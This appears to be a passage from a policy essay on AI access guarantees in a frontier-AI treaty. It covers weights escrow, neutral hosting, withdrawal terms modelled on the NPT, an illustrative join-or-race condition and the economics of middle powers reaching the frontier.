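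### Weights in escrow and a neutral host

A hospital needs a model as well as the chips to run it. A supplier could place its model's weights in escrow, where a third party would hold them and release them under agreed conditions. The supplier would encrypt the file and divide the key among, say, five custodians in different countries, so that any three could unlock the file together. No single government could then block a release, and a thief would have to obtain three parts of the key.

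Releasing the weights to the recipient would give it permanent access, but a supplier would object because the recipient would keep that access even if it later broke the treaty. It would be safer to release them to a neutral host, an international agency with its own data centre, which would run the model for the recipient without handing over the weights. The host could stop the service after such a breach.

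The escrow agreement would also have to override export controls. The diffusion rule would have let companies export the weights of the most powerful models only to organisations based in closely allied countries. A similar rule could stop a supplier from depositing its weights abroad or the custodians from passing them to the host. The supplier's government would have to consent when the treaty began, as with the uranium in the fuel bank.

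Speed matters much more for AI access than for reactor fuel. A state that draws on the fuel bank has to sign a contract and pay before workers prepare the cylinders and send them by train to a plant that turns the uranium into fuel. A ministry that runs its benefits system on a hosted model could not wait that long. The host would need to keep the model loaded on some of its chips, keep copies of the software that customers' products depend on, and practise the switch regularly. It would also need engineers who knew the model well, most of whom would work for the supplier.

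A neutral host has its own weaknesses. Holding several companies' weights in one place would make it a very attractive target for thieves. The country where it operated could seize the building. War could damage it, as the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE showed, so it would need at least two sites far apart. If only American companies could repair its chips, the United States could still disable it slowly by blocking repairs.

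Escrow and neutral hosting could be most useful during a dispute. A supplier that suspects distillation wants to stop the recipient's access to its newest model at once, before the recipient collects more answers, but the recipient's hospitals still need a model. The supplier could be allowed to suspend the newest model immediately while the neutral host provided an older one, with a limit on the number of requests. Neither side would then lose much before an independent official reached a decision. The recipient would gain less from distilling the older model, especially if it had already had access to it for a year.

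### Why models do not keep their value

Low-enriched uranium "does not deteriorate" and can be stored safely for many years, according to the IAEA's *What is Low Enriched Uranium (LEU) and how it is stored*. Fuel from 2019 will produce as much electricity in 2039 as it would have in 2019. Model weights don't decay either, but the chips that run them wear out, and the value of the weights depends on which models everyone else is using.

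If a treaty guaranteed access to the best model of 2026, recipients would still have that same model in 2029. By then, at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match it with one twenty-seventh of the original training computation, or use the same computation to train a much better model. The old model would translate documents as well as before, but it would be much less useful for finding flaws in a bank's software if attackers were using newer models. Exporters that relied on it might also fall behind their competitors.

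Companies also retire models, because serving an old one ties up chips and staff. A replacement may answer the same question differently, so a hospital whose software uses the old model would have to test that software again. A guarantee would have to state how long the supplier must keep each model running and how much notice it must give before retiring one.

The treaty could promise access to a model no more than a fixed time behind the frontier, rather than to a named model. The length of the delay would be hard to choose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American suppliers promised models no more than 12 months behind the frontier and Chinese companies sold their best ones freely, the guarantee would offer less than recipients could buy elsewhere. A much shorter delay would leave the supplier little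 time to discover whether a model was dangerous.

Alternatively, the supplier could promise access to whatever it sells to the public in its own country. This guarantee would adjust automatically and be easy to check. However, if suppliers stopped selling their best models to the public, as the restricted releases of 2026 suggest they might, the guarantee would shrink without anyone breaking it. A common limit on development would avoid most of these difficulties, because a stored model would then lose value much more slowly.

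### When a recipient leaves

The supplier fears that a recipient will take what it can from the exchange and then withdraw. Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. The treaty does not require it to return anything it received as a member, although some supply contracts do.

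North Korea is the only state to have used Article X. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, and claimed that only the one remaining day had to pass. As Finke notes, many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, but they could not stop North Korea from keeping its reactor and plutonium. A duty to return foreign supplies might have made little difference, because North Korea had built that reactor itself.

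*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would impose much stricter terms on withdrawal. Like the related draft by Scher and colleagues, it comes from MIRI. It repeats the NPT's wording on extraordinary events but requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must show that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI. The state must move all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of the country or make them permanently inoperable, under international oversight. The other parties could still attack its AI facilities after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

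| Agreement | Notice | Special terms |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | The state must explain its reasons |
| START, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty | 6 months | The state must explain its reasons |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | The state must explain its reasons, and a state at war stays bound until the war ends |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months | None |
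| MIRI's draft AI treaty | 12 months | The state must remove or disable its large chip clusters |

Finke wants a shorter notice period because a member may have a good reason to leave. A country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months. If a law-abiding member had to give a year's notice, the outsider could overtake it before it was free to respond. But Finke would allow no withdrawal at all if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

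A long notice period also protects the supplier only if inspectors stay until the end. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so a state that expelled the inspectors could finish several such runs in the year before its withdrawal took effect. The MIRI draft does not specify when during that year the chips must be removed. Removing them at the beginning would be safest for everyone else, but it would shut down hospitals and ministries in a country that was still a member.

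The duty to disable chips would not recover weights, which a departing official could carry out on a portable drive. It would limit what the state could do with them, but less than it might seem, because the draft applies only to clusters larger than 16 H100s. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 chips running the illustrative model could produce 32 answers a second, or nearly three million a day. That is plenty for a small team of hackers or for distillation, though far too few for a national service.

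The departing state may also have paid for the chips, and the withdrawal article provides no compensation, so the duty to hand them over looks more like confiscation than the return of borrowed goods. Leasing the chips instead of selling them would give the supplier a much clearer claim to them and leave the recipient with less to lose by returning them.

Chips with renewable licences would make withdrawal less dangerous, because the licences could expire, but they would also expose the recipient to the cut-off it fears. An international agency could issue the licences, but its members would sometimes disagree, so the treaty would have to settle whether the chips keep running or stop in a deadlock. The supplier would bear the risk in the first case and the recipient in the second. A reasonable compromise might be to renew licences automatically for civilian services on approved models and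 require a vote for anything else.

### Promising what companies own

The US government ran its own enrichment plants in 1980, yet it nearly failed to keep its promise to India. A government that promised access to AI would have to deliver models and data centres it does not own.

The easiest promise for a frontier state to make is not to interfere with supply. Under Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, one of the supply schemes the IAEA has approved, the government promises not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. A frontier state could similarly promise to let its companies serve treaty members unless an independent body finds a violation. That would protect recipients from sudden export bans and from threats to cut off access unless they make concessions on oil or tariffs. It would not help if a company refused to serve a poor country because doing so was unprofitable.

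To cover that case, the government could buy the service itself. At the early-2025 prices that Dennis and colleagues used, one exchange a day of 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out for each person in a country of 50 million would cost about $330 million a year. That is more than twice what the IAEA spent on assistance to all its members in 2024. Prices have been falling, and a large buyer would get a discount, but legislatures would have to approve the money every year. Paying several years in advance would make the promise more credible.

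A government could also pass a law requiring its companies to serve treaty members, as many countries require electricity companies to serve every household. The law would need an exception for models that a company considered too dangerous to release, and companies could abuse that exception. An independent panel could review each refusal, using the same evidence the company used. A simpler test would be whether the company sold the model to comparable customers at home.

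None of these laws would bind a later legislature. In the United States, a new act of Congress can override an earlier treaty in domestic law, though the country would still be in breach of the treaty under international law. A supplier government could make a breach more expensive by depositing money with an international agency, which would pay the recipient if access stopped without an approved reason. The payment could cover the cost of moving to another supplier, but it would not keep a hospital's software running in the meantime.

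## When a state would join, stay or leave

Before giving up frontier development, a government would compare the access the treaty promises with what it could get without joining. For most countries, the alternative is buying AI on the open market or using free models. A few could try to build frontier AI themselves, and the treaty depends most on those few agreeing not to.

### A condition for joining

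The comparison fits into one line. The condition below is only an illustration, made up for this purpose, and its numbers are not estimates. A state joins if

qB + R ≥ pV − C

The left side is the value of joining, where B is the value of treaty access beyond what outsiders can get, q is the chance that suppliers honour the promise, and R is the value of lower risk. The right side is the value of racing, where p is the chance that the state's own frontier programme succeeds, V is the gain if it does, and C is the programme's cost.

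Suppose B = 20, q = 0.6, R = 3, p = 0.1, V = 300 and C = 20. Joining is worth 0.6 × 20 + 3 = 15 and racing is worth 0.1 × 300 − 20 = 10, so the state joins, although small changes in these values can reverse the decision.

| Change | Value of the treaty | Value of racing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | Joins |
| q halves to 0.3 | 9 | 10 | Refuses |
| B halves to 10 | 9 | 10 | Refuses |
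| Shared assets raise p to 0.12 | 15 | 16 | Leaves |
| The state keeps half the value of its access after leaving | 15 | 16 | Leaves |

The fourth row shows the case O'Keefe worries about, in which a member leaves with what it received. Chips and training that raise its chance of success by only two percentage points are enough to make leaving better than staying. In the last row, the chance of success is unchanged, but the state takes assets such as model weights, worth half of the 12 it expected from access. Leaving is better than staying if the state can keep more than about 42 percent of that 12.

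Revocable access, such as a hosted model, avoids the problem in the last row because a state that leaves loses the access. But revocability lowers q, since a supplier could cut off a member that had broken no rule. With these numbers, the state would refuse to join if q fell below 0.35.

R is easy to overstate because a country outside the treaty also benefits when others stop racing. R should count only the risk that the country's own restraint removes, which is close to zero for a small country but could be large for a great power, particularly if other members would leave when it did.

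The right side cannot fall below zero, because a state can always choose not to race. At these values, a programme is worth starting only if its chance of success exceeds 20 ÷ 300, or 6.7 percent. A state with a smaller chance would join for any benefit that outweighs the burden of inspection.

### How sharing changes a race

A state's decision to race also depends on its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to be first to use a technology that brings a decisive advantage. As Hatz explains, the model combines the mutual fear of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent.

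Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each round. It then decides whether to use the technology at once or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. In one example, a state that uses the most powerful version it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster on each attempt, compared with 1 percent for a version one step weaker. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states.

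A lagging state waits when enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to have much chance of winning. It takes risks only if it catches up, so the race becomes more dangerous as the gap closes. When enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win with, the lagging state takes risks while still behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the state can achieve the same power with a 1 percent risk instead of 11 percent.

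The leader cannot share anything in the model, but Dennis and colleagues infer from it that technology that narrows the gap would improve a laggard's chance of winning, and so could draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. In the illustrative condition, raising that chance, p, from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the value of racing from −5, at which the state stays out, to 10. For a hostile laggard that is already taking risks, however, the same help might reduce the danger. A supplier would have to judge which kind of state it was dealing with, and a mistake in either direction could do harm.

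Even safety research can be risky to share. In an example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful versions of the technology if the risk per attempt is below about 17 percent, but neither uses it at all while one is behind if the risk is above about 20 percent. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues conclude that small advances can backfire when larger ones would help, not that states should withhold safety research. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the risk.

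Some experimental evidence supports the idea that those who fall behind in a race become more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But a simplified game is weak evidence about how governments would behave, since they have advisers, voters and far more to lose.

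*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, models a bargain much like an access guarantee. The laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is sure to finish first and avoids the accidents the laggard's research might have caused. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

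When the final prize is large and ordinary AI is moderately valuable, this bargain may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In the paper's example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more discoveries ahead would rather keep what it has, so both accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries.

For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because the research costs money and an accident could expose it.

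The laggard's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep its promises. If the leader paid in cash instead of sharing technology, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might never sign. Cash does work for some parameter values, including a few for which sharing technology does not. Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing knowledge, but do not model it separately. Hosted access seems to have the same problem as cash, since the recipient learns much less from using a model than from being taught how to build one.

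Under an AI treaty, hosted access is safest for the supplier, but it leaves the recipient with no good way to retaliate if the supplier breaks its promise. As the recipient's old programme falls further behind, q is likely to fall too. Outside guarantees such as escrow and a neutral host therefore matter most for hosted access, which is also the kind suppliers would be most willing to give.

### What a treaty adds to the market

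Most countries can already buy much of what an access guarantee would offer. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT in January 2025. In a summary of their report, they also note that people in more than 150 countries have made hundreds of millions of downloads of open models, whose weights anyone can obtain. They list this as a reason deliberate sharing might prove redundant.

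Open models limit B because a state can use them without promising anything. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for how far these models trail the frontier. Its comparison of national strategies puts the lag behind closed models at more than six months, but elsewhere it reports a lag of only three months for some open models in certain capabilities. The lag depends heavily on what the models have to do, and both figures date from November 2025.

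A promise of the newest models would therefore have given members a lead of a few months over outsiders, along with any cheaper computing power and technical help. That lead would hardly matter to a clinic that summarises patient records, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence. Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) report that after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, Canada, the European Union, Japan and other governments sought access to it to prevent attacks. These requests suggest that B is largest for models that suppliers do not sell freely.

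The lag could also grow. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press developers to stop releasing open models as these approach the level of today's most dangerous closed ones. Outsiders would then have weaker alternatives, so treaty access would be worth more. A supplier can raise B by giving members more or by letting outsiders have less. Both count equally in the condition, but a country that lost access it already had would reasonably see the second as coercion.

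Rival suppliers have the opposite effect. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 makes "shared benefits" one of its three main principles and includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) regard the proposal as an attempt to set the rules and speed the spread of technology to China and its allies, though they say an AI model wrote most of the section that makes this claim. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access in developing countries. An executive order of July 2025 created an American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad.

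Dennis and colleagues see such offers mainly as ways to win markets and diplomatic support. A country that can get chips or models in return for diplomatic support has less reason to give up frontier development for them. Chatham House describes a scenario in which middle powers (countries with some influence, but far less than the United States or China) commit fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. These countries would then gain from the treaty only what the alliance didn't already provide.

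Competition may also make promises more reliable, because a supplier that cuts off a recipient risks losing it to a rival. If B fell from 20 to 15 but q rose from 0.6 to 0.8, expected access would still be worth 12. Competition helps in this way only if the recipient can switch suppliers quickly.

The United States can also stop a model's release altogether. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the US government did this to Anthropic shortly before the 2026 G7 summit in France. The government may have had good reasons, but a country relying on American suppliers would have to allow for such decisions when estimating q.

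### Who could reach the frontier

Reaching the frontier is expensive, and staying there costs more. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and the leading chip cluster.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

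A national programme would also have to pay for research, failed experiments and a successor to each model. Brookings cites an estimate that American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and expects capital spending by five large American technology companies to exceed $700 billion in 2026. It considers scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars too small to change much.

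As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, but noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing frontier AI and might eventually bring their countries into that group. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, lists those three countries, along with Germany, Japan, South Korea and Israel, as trying to build "sovereign AI", meaning alternatives to American and Chinese technology. Many such projects aim for control over data and services, which does not require matching the world's best model. A treaty that banned only frontier development could therefore allow them.

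RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries like the United Kingdom and Canada will not win the race to build ever larger models but can do well by deploying AI. If so, even these fairly strong countries would give up little by joining. Countries with much less money and computing power would give up almost nothing. Their promises, like those of most NPT members, would be easy to obtain but would add little restraint.

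The few countries with a real chance of reaching the frontier would want much more in return than other members. If every member received the same package, suppliers would have to offer enough to satisfy the most capable countries, which is far more than they would need to recruit the rest. Separate deals would let suppliers give less overall, but would reward countries for starting programmes they could then offer to stop. Tristan Volpe's account of nuclear latency suggests some governments would start programmes for this purpose.

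Middle powers could compete more seriously in frontier AI by working together. Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on foreign models or fall behind by not using them. They propose a partnership that would pool chips, researchers and data to train frontier models for all its members, and cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

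In October 2025, by their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI chips equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. All 79,000 together would need about six months for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the formula used earlier for training time. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. A shortage of chips alone therefore wouldn't prevent one large training run, although the chips couldn't be used for anything else during it.

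Recruiting skilled people could be the harder problem. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The partnership might recruit from this group, but some of them already work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave. According to the memo, Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, in part because it had too few leading researchers.

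In *The Moonshot*, Leicht also favours a coalition, but one of liberal democracies. He thinks Europe has the economic base but lacks a frontier laboratory and the computing power to train a frontier model. Canada and Britain could supply technical talent. He expects the superpowers to use trade and security co-operation to put pressure on such a project, which would add to C. Brookings is more doubtful about scale, since no coalition of middle powers could match American spending. It favours concentrating on uses where security and legal control matter more than cost.

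Co-operation so far is much more modest. ICT Business' *Canada and Germany Step Up AI Cooperation* reports that the two countries have agreed to work together on secure computing capacity, research and training, and to set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance. But even a plan for a joint model could affect treaty negotiations. In the illustrative condition, sharing costs might halve C to 10, which would raise the value of racing from 10 to 20 and lead the state to refuse to join. If sharing the prize also cut V to 250, racing would be worth 15, the same as joining. Negotiators might have to make the treaty's offer to the coalition as a whole, and do so before its members had spent so much that they would want to continue.

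Dodge and Hochberg think no offer would be enough. They argue that several governments see frontier AI as essential to their power, that inspectors could not verify limits on it, and that China would cheat while the United States obeyed. They want the United States to unilaterally deny the technology to China and its allies and to move as fast as it can.

If V were 1,000 in the illustration, racing would be worth 80 and the original offer of 15 would be far too small. But a state with a 1 percent chance of success would still lose by racing, since 0.01 × 1,000 − 20 = −10. The objection therefore applies most strongly to China and perhaps a few other states. It also leaves out R, which could be very large if the same technology threatened everyone, including the winner.

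### Dependence and coercion

Some critics object that conditional access would keep poorer countries dependent even if it worked as intended. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" may amount to dependency and reinforce American and Chinese power. They point out that poorer countries have usually failed to get a fair share of the medical products developed from their genetic resources, despite several international agreements. Poorer countries have also gained little from space technology, although the United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind.

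Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier state could use other states' dependence to coerce them. It could demand political concessions in return for continued access, as countries that control oil or financial networks do. It could also prevent a recipient from building its own industry by barring it from developing competing models or requiring it to use only the supplier's cloud services. An access guarantee would deliberately include a version of the ban on competing models, so better drafting could reduce this problem but not remove it.

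A broken promise could also leave a country worse off than if it had never received one, because it might have closed its own projects, trained its staff on foreign systems and stopped looking for other suppliers. If L is the loss from being cut off, the expected benefit of access becomes

qB − (1 − q)L

With B = 20, q = 0.6 and L = 20, the expected value of access is 12 − 8 = 4. If L is 40, it falls to −4. Access is worth having only if q is greater than L ÷ (B + L), so a country that would suffer more from a cut-off needs a more reliable promise. In the original example, a loss of 20 would reduce the value of the treaty from 15 to 7, and the state would refuse to join.

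The case for accepting conditional access anyway is that most poor countries would depend on foreign AI even without a treaty. They cannot afford a frontier programme, so they would rent the same models at the market price, with no protection if the supplier cut them off. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues argue that AI could help by raising productivity and improving services such as health care and education. A government that refused this help to keep open the option of a frontier programme it would never build could harm its citizens.

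This argument is strongest if the treaty leaves recipients free to do everything except frontier development. They could train smaller models, use open ones and buy from several suppliers, which would reduce L and let them build skills. With those freedoms and a ban on cutting off access for political reasons, the poorest countries would probably be better off joining. The benefit is less clear for a country like India, which has the market and the engineers to build much more of its own AI.

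Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India could use its position to get better terms for others as well. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so a threat to buy elsewhere would give it some leverage. They want India to ask for help developing frontier systems locally as well as access to foreign ones. That help would give recipients more independence, but it is also the kind most likely to raise p.
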